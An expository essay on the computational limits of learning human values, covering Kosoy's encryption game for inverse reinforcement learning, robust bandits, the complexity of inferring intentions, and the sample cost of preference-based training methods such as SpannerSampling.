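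In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The environment contains a Gamemaster, which knows α. Leaving out one player who comes in later, an episode runs as follows:

1. The Gamemaster creates two pairs of keys and posts the two public keys.
2. The teacher writes two random messages of zeros and ones, encrypts one with each key, and posts the encrypted versions.
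3. The Gamemaster decrypts both messages and posts a list of positions for each. A message's checksum is 1 if an odd number of its listed positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The message 1011 with positions 1 and 2, for example, has a checksum of 1. The Gamemaster tosses a coin before choosing the lists. On heads it makes the two checksums differ, and on tails it makes both of them the opposite of α.
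4. The teacher opens one message by posting its original text. Anyone can check the text by encrypting it again with the public key.
5. The teacher receives 2 if the opened message has checksum α, and 1 if it has the other checksum.

The teacher's value is thus a taste for opening messages with one checksum and not the other. On heads the teacher opens the preferred message and receives 2. On tails neither message is the preferred kind, so the teacher opens one at random and receives 1. There are four cases:

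| Preferred checksum (α) | Coin | Checksum of the opened message | Checksum of the unopened message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Tails | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Heads | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Tails | 0 | 0 |

The student can compute the third column, but it is an even mix of zeros and ones whichever checksum the teacher prefers. The fourth column is always the opposite of α. All the evidence about the teacher's value is therefore in the message the teacher leaves closed.

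A student with unlimited computation could learn α from a single episode by encrypting every possible text until one matched the closed message. For a 2,000-bit message, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ texts to try. Needing only the checksum rather than the whole text does not help, because Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that a fast way to guess such a checksum noticeably better than chance would give a fast way to recover the text. Watching more episodes only gives the student more closed messages.

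The remaining player, the Adversary, keeps the teacher from revealing the bit through a predictable habit. On tails, for instance, a teacher who preferred 0 might always open the first message. The Adversary guesses in advance which message the teacher will open, and the teacher loses a point if the guess is right and the opened message has the wrong checksum. The Adversary makes a similar bet on patterns in the encrypted messages. The teacher can do no better than choose at random, which leaves no clue to the bit and lowers the average reward from 1.5 to 0.75.

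Kosoy's proof uses a type of encryption called a trapdoor permutation. The best-known candidate is RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. Kosoy thinks the proof doesn't need this particular type, and cryptographers can build closely related functions from LWE. Even if public-key encryption were impossible, a version of the result would hold as long as some functions were easy to compute but hard to reverse, though its environment would take more than polynomial time to run.

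### Is the environment too hostile?

Readers of the post objected that an environment designed to defeat the learner shows little about ordinary ones, and one wrote that it is no surprise that a hostile environment can prevent learning. Kosoy replied that this is not obvious in advance, since some learning algorithms cope with hostile environments by randomising their choices. The Adversary also matters less than it seems, because a teacher without one could still choose at random.

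Another reader argued that computational complexity stops people in practice only when someone has deliberately made a problem hard, as cryptographers do. Satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT are NP-hard, yet software solves many useful cases. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-hard, but people accept approximate routes.

Kosoy disagreed, arguing that complexity must be holding people back in practice, because someone who could solve arbitrary satisfiability problems quickly could almost fully automate electronic and mechanical design, prove theorems by machine and solve protein folding. The examples of theorem proving and protein folding now favour the critic. AI systems prove hard theorems and neural networks predict the structures of most proteins well, without a fast general method for satisfiability, because the cases that people cared about were easier than the worst case.

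Kosoy replied that an approximately correct learner may still cause a catastrophe if value is fragile. Kosoy also cited Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin's result that, if cryptography is possible at all, some NP-complete problems are hard on average even when their instances come from an almost uniform distribution. Hard instances of these problems are therefore not rare. But the result gives no reason to think that human behaviour follows such a distribution.

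Kosoy's main reply was that anyone who thinks such environments are a special case should define a natural class that excludes them but is still rich enough to contain other agents as complex as the learner. Nobody in the discussion offered one. Because the subject is AI safety, Kosoy put the burden of proof on those who consider these environments exceptional. Kosoy guessed that in a typical environment a learner could extract some, but not all, of the important information about a person's values.

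Unlike most environments, the construction has a Gamemaster that knows the teacher's value and uses it to cancel the evidence. When the coin lands tails, the Gamemaster gives the teacher two bad options chosen to make the visible choices uninformative. A path along a river does not change in response to what the commuter likes. Other people might adjust someone's options in this way if they knew that person's preferences and had a reason to conceal them, so the worry is more plausible when a learner watches people bargain or compete.

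In a later interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described evidence for both sides. Theorems show that learning is infeasible for arbitrary data, even when a neural network could represent the right answer perfectly. Yet neural networks learn a great deal from real text, images and sound. Kosoy infers that the real world has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it is made of parts that can be studied separately, but nobody has a mathematical description of this property. So the natural class that Kosoy asked for in the discussion probably exists, but it is unknown whether it includes the behaviour from which a system would learn human values.

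### Asking, and taking turns in secret

One reader of *IRL is hard* pointed out that the student could ask. The teacher could use one episode to send a signal, for example by opening the first message if α is 0 and the second if α is 1. The teacher would lose at most a few points, and the student would learn α.

Kosoy had anticipated this and granted that a teacher who cares enough about future episodes would accept a loss in the current one to send the signal. But the signal works only if teacher and student share a code, and Kosoy doubted that a fallible person could adapt such a code to an advanced AI. Kosoy also replied that people cannot state their values formally.

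That reply is a convincing objection to asking people for a complete description, but a weaker one to asking them for comparisons. People who cannot define a good letter can still say which of two drafts is better. In Kosoy's game, the learner could avoid an infeasible calculation if the teacher honestly answered one question about which checksum it prefers. As with noisy parity, a different kind of evidence removes an obstacle that more of the same evidence would not. However, people may be unable to make some comparisons reliably, and a later section discusses judgments that take a lot of effort to work out.

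The student could also learn by acting. When it takes the teacher's place, it writes both messages itself, so it knows both checksums. On tails, both checksums equal the opposite of α, so the student would discover α within a few episodes. The Gamemaster could prevent this by making the checksums differ whenever the student is in control, but only if it knows who is in control.

Kosoy's proposed escape is to keep this secret, as when either a person or an AI might be running the same social media account. In each episode the student picks at random from four options:

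- act like a teacher who prefers 0
- act like a teacher who prefers 1
- let the real teacher act
- act on its best current guess about α

The environment must then treat all of these alike. If the Gamemaster always makes the checksums differ, the real teacher always opens a message with checksum α, and the student can learn the bit by watching. If the Gamemaster keeps tossing its coin, each episode the student plays has an even chance of revealing the bit, and after ten episodes the chance of still not knowing it is below one in a thousand. The fourth option also lets the student outperform the teacher, which imitation would not.

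Kosoy expected this idea to give a polynomial-time student with good guarantees in arbitrary environments, but offered only a sketch. Real environments may also respond to who is in control. For example, followers of the account might recognise the AI's style.

A later post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee for a related setting, in which the agent can at any moment hand the decision to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. If the agent's list of candidate worlds includes the true one, it obtains nearly all the achievable reward in the long run. The advisor may make random mistakes, but serious ones must be rare, and the advisor must avoid situations in which someone could corrupt or manipulate them. Kosoy's follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, describes the assumption about the advisor as "rather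 strong".

The theorem also ignores limits on computation. In the encryption game, an agent without such limits could have decrypted the closed message anyway. It therefore remains open whether secret switching works in general for a student that has to be fast.

### When the true model is not on the list

Kosoy's student knows the rules of the game and lacks only one bit. A system that learns from people will usually be worse off, because none of its hypotheses will be exactly right. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid when agents learn about each other. Suppose Alice has a list of strategies that Bob might be using. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If Bob learns about Alice in the same way, his strategy may then be missing from her list. The same problem could arise when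 a person adapts to an assistant that is learning about them.

The usual remedy is to require only that the learner do nearly as well as its best available hypothesis. For demonstrations, this creates a gap between data and computation. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study a learner that imitates sequences of *H* steps when no available model matches the demonstrator exactly. They measure a model's error by how far its distribution over whole sequences is from the demonstrator's.

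The standard method trains the model to predict each step from the ones before it. The trained model's error can be about *H* times that of the best available model, where *H* is the number of steps. With 1,000 steps, if the best available model has an error of 0.0001, the trained model's error can be about 0.1. A learner with unlimited computation can use the same data to keep its error within a constant multiple of the best available model's, however long the sequences are.

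For models that are linear in known features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even one that grows like a power of log *H*, if noisy parity is as hard as researchers believe. When each step has only two options, the learner can still reduce the factor from about *H* to about *H*/*K* by treating *K* steps at a time as a block. The running time is polynomial for any fixed *K* but rises steeply as *K* grows. A factor like √*H* may still be achievable in polynomial time.

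This gap exists even without an opponent that reacts to the learner, although the demonstrator's behaviour is still a worst case, with a noisy parity spread thinly over the steps. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only the demonstrator's actions and cannot look up how likely each one was, as a developer can when the demonstrator is another AI model.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

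Robust bandits offer a different remedy. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. In the robust version, a hypothesis only has to limit what can happen, rather than predict each outcome, and an adversary chooses freely within those limits.

Suppose an assistant books lunch for someone who rates each meal out of ten. Under the true hypothesis, the average rating is between 5 and 9 at the first restaurant and between 6 and 7 at the second, depending on the person's moods, which the assistant does not try to model. The highest guaranteed average is 6, at the second restaurant. Regret is the amount by which the assistant's total falls short of 6 per meal. The assistant can keep regret low without finding out what causes the moods.

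Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, possibly of many dimensions. The reward is a known linear function, and unknown linear equations connect each option with its average outcomes. A technical condition excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes. The algorithm tracks which combinations of option and outcome it has good evidence for. It chooses the option that looks best under an optimistic reading of that evidence, and keeps choosing it until the average outcome is surprising enough to require an update.

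Over *T* rounds, the regret grows like √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. For a million rounds this is about 1,000, ignoring the other factors. Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm had a regret of order *T*^(2/3), or about 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from their notes.

Small changes to the setting make it NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, such as the set of all ways to divide one unit among several categories.
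- The options form a shape with flat faces and many corners, such as a cube in many dimensions.
- The effect of an outcome in the equations depends on which option the learner chose.

In these three cases, planning is already hard. Even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not quickly find the best option, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, possibly a randomised one. Corners alone do not cause the difficulty, because a fast method still exists when the options form a simplex, which has few corners, and the outcomes form a ball.

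Another example separates learning from planning, and it resembles the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends. The hidden hypothesis is a group of 300 people. In every round the learner names 300 people and sees a network in which all members of the hidden group are linked. Its reward is the share of linked pairs among the people it named. A learner that knows the group can name it, but one that doesn't may see the same network every time, and to keep its regret low it has to find 300 people who are all linked. If it could always do this in polynomial time, for groups and networks of any size, it would solve the clique problem.

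A person's ratings can serve as the outcome in a robust bandit, as in the lunch example, so the framework can describe a system that learns what someone likes without a complete model of them. The tractable case shows that this can be feasible even with incomplete hypotheses, but it depends on a particular geometry, and nobody has shown that human preferences fit it. The hidden-group example also means that a developer cannot assume a person's values are easy to learn just because they would be easy to serve once known.

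## How hard is it to infer what someone intends?

To be useful in the next five minutes, an assistant only needs to know what a person is trying to do, not everything the person values. Cognitive scientists have studied what makes this smaller inference computationally demanding, because they want to explain how people make it so quickly.

### Two steps in a kitchen

The standard model is Bayesian inverse planning, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed in the 2000s. It assumes that people tend to choose efficient actions for their goals, and it works backwards from the actions with Bayes' rule:

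P(goal given actions) ∝ P(actions given goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions.

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen at an hour when they make tea 70% of the time and pasta 30%. They start by filling the kettle, which they do 90% of the time when making tea and 40% when making pasta. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for tea and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for pasta, so the probability of tea rises to 0.63/0.75, or 84%. Then they take out a large saucepan, which they do 2% of the time when making tea and 80% when making pasta. The products become 0.63 × 0.02 = 0.0126 for tea and 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096 for pasta, so pasta is now more likely, at 88%.

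In the full model, the observer gets figures like the 90% and the 40% by planning, which means working out how someone with each goal would probably act. The figures therefore depend on a model of the errors people make, and a different error model could reverse the conclusion, as with the person who keeps pressing snooze. They also take a lot of computation, because the observer has to plan for every candidate goal.

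### Several goals at once

The number of candidate intentions grows quickly because people pursue several goals at once. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone who starts tying their shoelaces, stops to scratch their chin, and then finishes the laces. Stopping is inefficient if the person only wants to tie their laces, but efficient if they also want to get rid of an itch. The observer therefore has to compare combinations of goals, and 30 goals that a person may or may not have give over a billion combinations.

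A person's possible goals have to be judged together, because an action that is evidence for one goal may be explained by another. Filling a kettle is evidence that someone wants tea. But if a saucepan on the stove makes it clear that they are cooking pasta, the pasta explains the kettle too, and the kettle is no longer much of a reason to think that they also want tea.

Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard in general, as Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, set out. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate what this means with running times for a polynomial method and an exponential one:

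| Size of the problem (*n*) | Time if it grows as *n*² | Time if it grows as 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

The figures correspond to 100,000 steps a second, but a faster computer would not make the exponential method feasible for large problems, as with the salad bar.

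NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so Blokpoel and colleagues also asked which restrictions make the problem easy. One restriction limits the number of values per goal, meaning the forms a goal can take. For example, the goal of having a hot drink might have the values none, tea, coffee and cocoa. In the table below, a fast method's running time may grow steeply with the quantities that are small, but only polynomially with everything else. The negative answers depend on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

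| What is small | Is there a fast method? |
|---|---|
| The number of goals and the values per goal | Yes |
| The doubt about the best combination and the values per goal | Yes |
| The number of observed actions, the possible actions at each step and the number of goals | No |
| The number of observed actions, the possible actions at each step and the values per goal | No |

Inferring what someone intends can be hard even if they have few goals, because three goals with a thousand possible values each give a billion combinations. It can also be hard if we observe few of their actions, since a single observation of someone carrying a box may be relevant to dozens of goals.

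Roughly speaking, it helps if the best combination is very probable, because all the others must share the remaining probability. If the best combination has a probability of 80%, then at any stage of the search only one setting of the goals considered so far can have a probability that high, and the observer can discard the rest.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People's actions also depend on their beliefs, including their beliefs about one another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves the room and Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, an observer has to keep track of what Sally has and hasn't seen.

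*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) proves that updating beliefs about beliefs in this way is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

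Inferring what someone intends is NP-hard even with one person and one level of nesting. When thoughts are nested more deeply, as in "she thinks that I think that she knows", several studies have found that people's performance drops sharply from about the fourth level. But limiting the depth did not turn a hard problem into an easy one in any of the cases that van de Pol and colleagues settled, although they left two combinations of restrictions open.

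The problem is hard because of the number of things that may have happened. While Sally is away, the marble may move or stay, so there are two possibilities to track. Ten such events can multiply the number of situations by 1,024, and thirty can multiply it by about a billion. The problem is tractable if both the number of events and the number of possibilities per event are small, but limiting only one isn't enough. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in reasoning about change in general. Deep nesting may still be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

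Nesting does affect which notation a modeller can use. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) points out that Bayesian networks, the diagrams of probabilistic dependence behind the results on goal inference, cannot represent inference about someone else's inference. Probabilistic programs can, but that inference may still be slow to compute.

### Why are people so quick?

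People usually understand what someone is doing within seconds, but the best models of this ability seem to need an impossible amount of time outside toy problems. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) calls this the tractability paradox. The usual reply is that people only approximate the calculation.

Kwisthout and van Rooij object that "approximate" can mean several things. An approximate answer may be almost as probable as the best one, resemble it, or have a good chance of being it. An answer can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, if pasta has a probability of 51% and tea 49%, tea is almost as probable as the best answer but does not resemble it. Finding an approximate answer in any of these senses is still intractable for unrestricted problems.

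Intent can be hard to infer when the best explanation of someone's behaviour depends on background facts that the observer can't see. The observer could imagine random versions of those facts, find the best explanation for each, and take a majority vote. If one of two explanations is best in 90% of the versions, five samples identify it with 99% confidence. If it is best in 50.1%, the same confidence takes about 1.4 million samples. With 50 yes-or-no background facts, its share can exceed half by as little as one part in 2⁵⁰, too little for any feasible number of samples to detect.

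Sampling works when the background facts rarely change the answer, each variable has few values, and the dependencies between variables are mostly local, but finding the answer with certainty remains intractable even then. So approximation can be a necessary part of explaining people's speed, but only if the situations they face are also restricted in some way.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, reject several other ways to avoid the intractability problem. They argue that unconscious computation is still computation, and that evolution cannot have stored answers for situations nobody has ever met. Rules of thumb are fast, but they must disagree with the model on infinitely many inputs, so the model would no longer describe what people do. They suggest instead that people solve the problem only under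 normal conditions, much as birds can fly in ordinary air but not in an extreme storm.

One proposal about where those conditions come from is mindshaping, which the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has developed most fully. Imitation, teaching and social norms make people behave alike, which makes their intentions easier to infer. For example, someone standing in line at a bus stop is almost certainly waiting for a bus, because that is what people do there.

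Zeppi and Blokpoel checked this proposal against the complexity results. Rituals may reduce the number of actions an observer has to interpret, but that doesn't make the problem tractable. Habits may reduce the number of goals people pursue at once, and norms may make each action less ambiguous. Either would help if each goal also had few possible values, which every known tractable case requires, but Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mindshaping mechanism that would produce this condition. Sharing intentions with one's neighbours is not enough, because the set of shared intentions can be enormous.

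They suggest that people may instead pick out the relevant intentions before comparing them. This is plausible, but it leaves unexplained how people recognise what is relevant without examining everything.

### Methods that do less work

Older methods for inferring goals compute the best behaviour for every possible goal before interpreting any actions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, avoid this by assuming that people plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again, so the observer can also work in steps. Their algorithm keeps about ten guesses per goal, each with its own partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or departs from it, and it gives more weight to guesses that match what the person does.

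One test was a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, one of which the agent wanted. The algorithm took 0.86 seconds per observed step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Halfway through, the algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, while the standard method did no better than chance. In a computer-security task with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, the algorithm took 28 seconds per step and the standard method took 1,069. The standard method was faster only in the smallest task, a taxi grid with 125 states.

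The assumption about planning also changes what the observer concludes from failure. An agent in the maze may spend its only key on the nearest door and then be unable to reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the gem, because a short-sighted planner would make that mistake. In a pilot study with eight people, the algorithm's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the older method, even with the agent's paths supplied in advance. This supports limited planning as an error model for puzzles like these, though the sample is small.

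Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the algorithm a short list of possible goals, which people don't have in everyday life. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) tests a model that doesn't need the list, because it uses visible cues to propose a few goals and applies Bayes' rule only to those. Participants had to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. The model was about as accurate as an exact calculation over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation, and it predicted people's guesses better. It also accounted for how misleading cues led people astray. This is some evidence for the kind of relevance filter that Zeppi and Blokpoel had in mind.

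Language models can suggest goals a person might have in situations that no programmer has described in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate a few hypotheses about a person's goals and beliefs, and to estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. The system starts with a small model of the person and adds to it only if the answer remains uncertain.

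In one test question, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them unnoticed, and the florist starts arranging them for a customer. The task is to judge whether the florist believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's initial model left out the florist's actions and gave a probability of 50%. The system then added the florist's action and goal. The decisive evidence was already in the story, because the florist was arranging the roses, and someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged ones.

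AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the 2024 language model it runs on. Without the step that discards unlikely hypotheses, AutoToM was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system, which infers goals one step at a time and uses a much larger language model to estimate how likely each action is. A small model trained on household tasks adjusts the large model's estimates. The system correctly answered 81.3% of questions about people searching for objects in simulated homes, while human participants correctly answered 93.0%. Without the adjustment, a model with 405 billion parameters reached 69.4%. Smaller models were less accurate on tasks with more steps.

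*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares those predictions with what the person actually did. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output likely goals and their probabilities directly, so most of the computation happens during training rather than each time the model is used.

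None of these systems solves the general problem. They are fast because they evaluate few candidate goals, and the right goal may not be among them. The probabilities of those candidates still add up to 100%, so a system can assign a high probability to a wrong goal when the right one is missing. Test questions like the one about the florist don't reveal this risk, because they supply the possible answers.

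### Is it ambiguity or search?

An observer may be unsure of someone's goal because the evidence is ambiguous or because the search is unfinished. After the first step in the kitchen, the evidence was ambiguous. The correct probability of tea was 84%, and more computation would not have changed it. Seeing the saucepan changed it, and so would asking the person. When the search is the problem, the evidence may make one combination of goals 99% probable while the observer has no feasible way to find it.

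Van Rooij and colleagues show in *Intentional communication* that working out what a signal means can be intractable even when one meaning is overwhelmingly likely, because the observer has to allow for every combination of goals the person has besides conveying the message. A driver who signals to another car that its lights are off, for example, is also trying to drive safely and stay on route. If the person has few other goals, a clear signal is enough. Otherwise, more evidence of the same kind may not help, just as it didn't help the student in the encryption game.

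The person could try to be easier to understand, but this is harder still, because they have to search for actions that the observer will interpret correctly. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this search can be intractable even with few goals of either kind, unless the sequence of actions is also short.

Asking a question can reduce both problems. The answer to "Are you making pasta?" resolves an ambiguity and fixes one goal, which halves the number of combinations left to search. Twenty such answers would reduce 2⁵⁰ combinations to 2³⁰, cutting the search from 13 days to about a second at a billion combinations a second. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) supports this for conversation with simulations and a complexity analysis. In linguistics, repair means dealing with a misunderstanding,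 for instance by asking the speaker to clarify. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), earlier systems for recognising intent, including those built on language models, instead inferred it entirely from the actions and instructions they already had.

Ambiguous evidence and too little computation can produce the same result. In the gem maze, the standard method gave each of the three gems a probability of about a third, as if the agent's path revealed nothing. Given the same path, the newer algorithm usually picked the right gem, so the even split came from an unfinished calculation. A developer can check for this by giving a system more computing time on the same evidence. If the probabilities change, search was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the evidence may be ambiguous, or the system may never have evaluated the right goal.

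## If the reward can be learned, how hard is it to find behaviour that scores well?

An assistant that knows what someone wants may still be unable to provide it. At the salad bar, 465 ratings were enough to learn a person's tastes, but nobody has a fast method for finding the best salad at a larger bar. A chat assistant faces a similar problem, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Its main advantage is that it starts from a base model that already assigns higher probability to sensible replies than to gibberish.

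In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) work out how much a base model reduces the search. They count reward queries and samples separately. In a reward query, a person or an automatic checker scores one reply, so the number of reward queries measures data. A sample is one reply drawn from the model, and the number of samples measures computation. The learner can discard a sample without having it scored, so it may use far more samples than reward queries.

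### A penalty for leaving the base model

The learner describes each reply by *d* features and scores it with a weighted sum of them. A linear softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities by adjusting those of the base model, π₀:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(score(x, y) / β)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and the positive number β sets the penalty for drifting from the base model π₀. The learner tries to find a policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), with both averages taken over the policy's replies. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy under this penalty is the linear softmax policy that uses the true reward as its score.

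The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and replies, between the probability the best policy gives a reply and the probability the base model gives it. A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the range of the rewards.

Suppose a hospital asks for a nurses' rota. A good rota is worth 1, the others are worth about 0, and the base model writes a good one once in a million tries. Writing a good one every time would carry a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β. If β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1. The best policy then writes a good rota 99.8% of the time, and the coverage coefficient is just under a million. If β is 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the reward, so the best policy writes a good rota only about 2% of the time and the coefficient is about 22,000.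 A stronger penalty makes the search easier because the best policy writes good rotas less often.

### Few judgments, many samples

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of five features of the rota, such as the share of nurses' requests it grants. According to Foster and colleagues, about *d*²/ε² reward queries can be enough whatever the base model, where *d* is the number of features and ε is the allowed shortfall in reward minus penalty. For five features and an ε of 0.1, that is 2,500 queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

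If the learner can only draw rotas from the base model, it needs about a million samples on average to see a good one, and 4.6 million to have a 99% chance of seeing one. Further judgments do not reduce these numbers, because even a learner that knows the weights can only recognise a good rota once it has drawn one.

Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for a more powerful learner, one that can sample from the linear softmax policy with any weights it chooses. In their construction only one reply has a high reward, and the features of the others reveal nothing about it. The learner can steer towards this reply only if its weights already point almost exactly the right way, and finding such weights by trial takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*. Alternatively, it can have people judge at least an eighth of all possible replies. If it does neither, it has to sample until the reply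 turns up by chance, and the number of samples needed is at least of the order of the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R_max/β).

The bound matters mainly for large problems, since with five features the learner could try many weights. For rewards with a range of 1, the simple form of the bound holds only with at least 1/β³ features, and the exact theorem has exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β). With β = 0.01 and a million features, the bound can reach 5 × 10²¹ samples if coverage is poor enough, while *d*²/ε² gives 10¹⁴ reward queries for ε = 0.1. Because the theorem concerns the number of samples, it does not depend on any unproven assumption about complexity.

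### Choosing which replies to ask about

A simple training method draws two replies from the current model, asks a person which is better, updates the model and repeats. People judge only the replies it draws, so if the model rarely gives good ones (poor coverage), the method needs more judgments as well as more samples. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with only two possible replies in which such a method can fail for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 if β is 0.01. This happens because the base model gives the better reply so rarely that nobody gets to judge it.

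The XPO method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the model away from replies typical of the base model. This term reduces the number of judgments needed to about *d*²/ε². But it also makes the objective non-convex, and nobody knows how to minimise that objective in polynomial time, even for linear softmax policies.

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, leaves the base model as it is and does extra computation when it generates replies. It has two phases:

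1. It draws many pairs of replies from the base model and asks for scores only when the two replies differ in a way that earlier judgments do not cover. If people have already judged rotas that differ in night shifts and others that differ in days off, a pair that differs in both adds little. The number of pairs worth asking about is polynomial in *d*, however many the algorithm draws.
2. It fits the weights to the scores so far, draws replies from the base model, and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(score/β). It asks for scores of the replies it keeps, then fits the weights again. Where the first phase provided too little evidence, it ignores the estimated reward. Otherwise a wrong estimate could send it looking for replies far rarer than any the best policy needs.

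Poor coverage therefore increases the number of samples needed but not the number of judgments. For rewards with a range of 1, the number of judgments is about *d*²/β divided by the smaller of ε and β, which is 10,000 for the rota if β is 0.05. The number of samples is proportional to the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound requires, but the other factors are large. For the rota, the guarantee allows up to about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples, and Foster and colleagues do not settle how far that number can be reduced. The finished policy also has to search each time someone uses it, drawing about a million samples per rota.

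Foster and colleagues proved that, if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no method that changes only the training objective can do as well as SpannerSampling. Such a method samples the replies to be judged from a linear softmax policy. The proof builds a logic puzzle into the features, so that every such policy nearly always gives an empty, uninformative reply unless its weights already solve much of the puzzle. The method therefore wastes its judgments on empty replies, which SpannerSampling can discard.

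In October 2026, Fortnow reported a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that also covers the randomised version, which this theorem assumes. The theorem therefore no longer rules out an efficient objective for linear softmax policies, though nobody has shown that one exists. Foster and colleagues had already left open whether an objective that produces a different kind of policy could make exploration efficient.

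A simpler form of the same idea has already reduced the number of judgments needed in practice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) draws sixteen replies to each prompt and requests a judgment on the pair about which a hundred small networks disagree most. For a question about the tone of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". With fewer than 20,000 judgments, a 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000. A larger model simulated the human judgments, and part of the gain came from updating the assistant as judgments arrived. Sixteen samples are enough to avoid redundant questions, but they would almost never include a one-in-a-million reply.

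### Searching one step at a time

A reply can be rare even when every step in it is common. Suppose a good rota requires 20 correct choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If a reliable checker assessed each choice as the model made it, the model would need two tries per choice on average, or 40 in all.

Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can get a gain of this kind even if people judge only complete replies. A second algorithm works backwards from the last step and learns the value of partial replies. Its running time depends on coverage per step, which can be 2 even when coverage for the whole reply is 2 to the power of the reply's length. The result assumes that the best policy is a linear softmax at every step, which can be false even if the reward of a complete reply is linear. The other factors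 in the running time are also much larger than for SpannerSampling.

Without such an assumption, judging only complete replies may provide too little information. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study prompts with exactly one correct reply, where the only feedback is whether a complete reply is right. If the base model gives the correct reply with probability α, the number of reward queries grows like 1/α. If the model does no better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the reply, for any learning method. With accurate feedback after every step, it grows roughly in proportion to the length.

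Another experiment used artificial replies of 128 tokens. For four of the 32 kinds of prompt, the base model's chance of a correct reply was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 rounds of training on final verdicts, the chances for those four were still close to zero, whereas training on verdicts after each step raised the average chance across the four.

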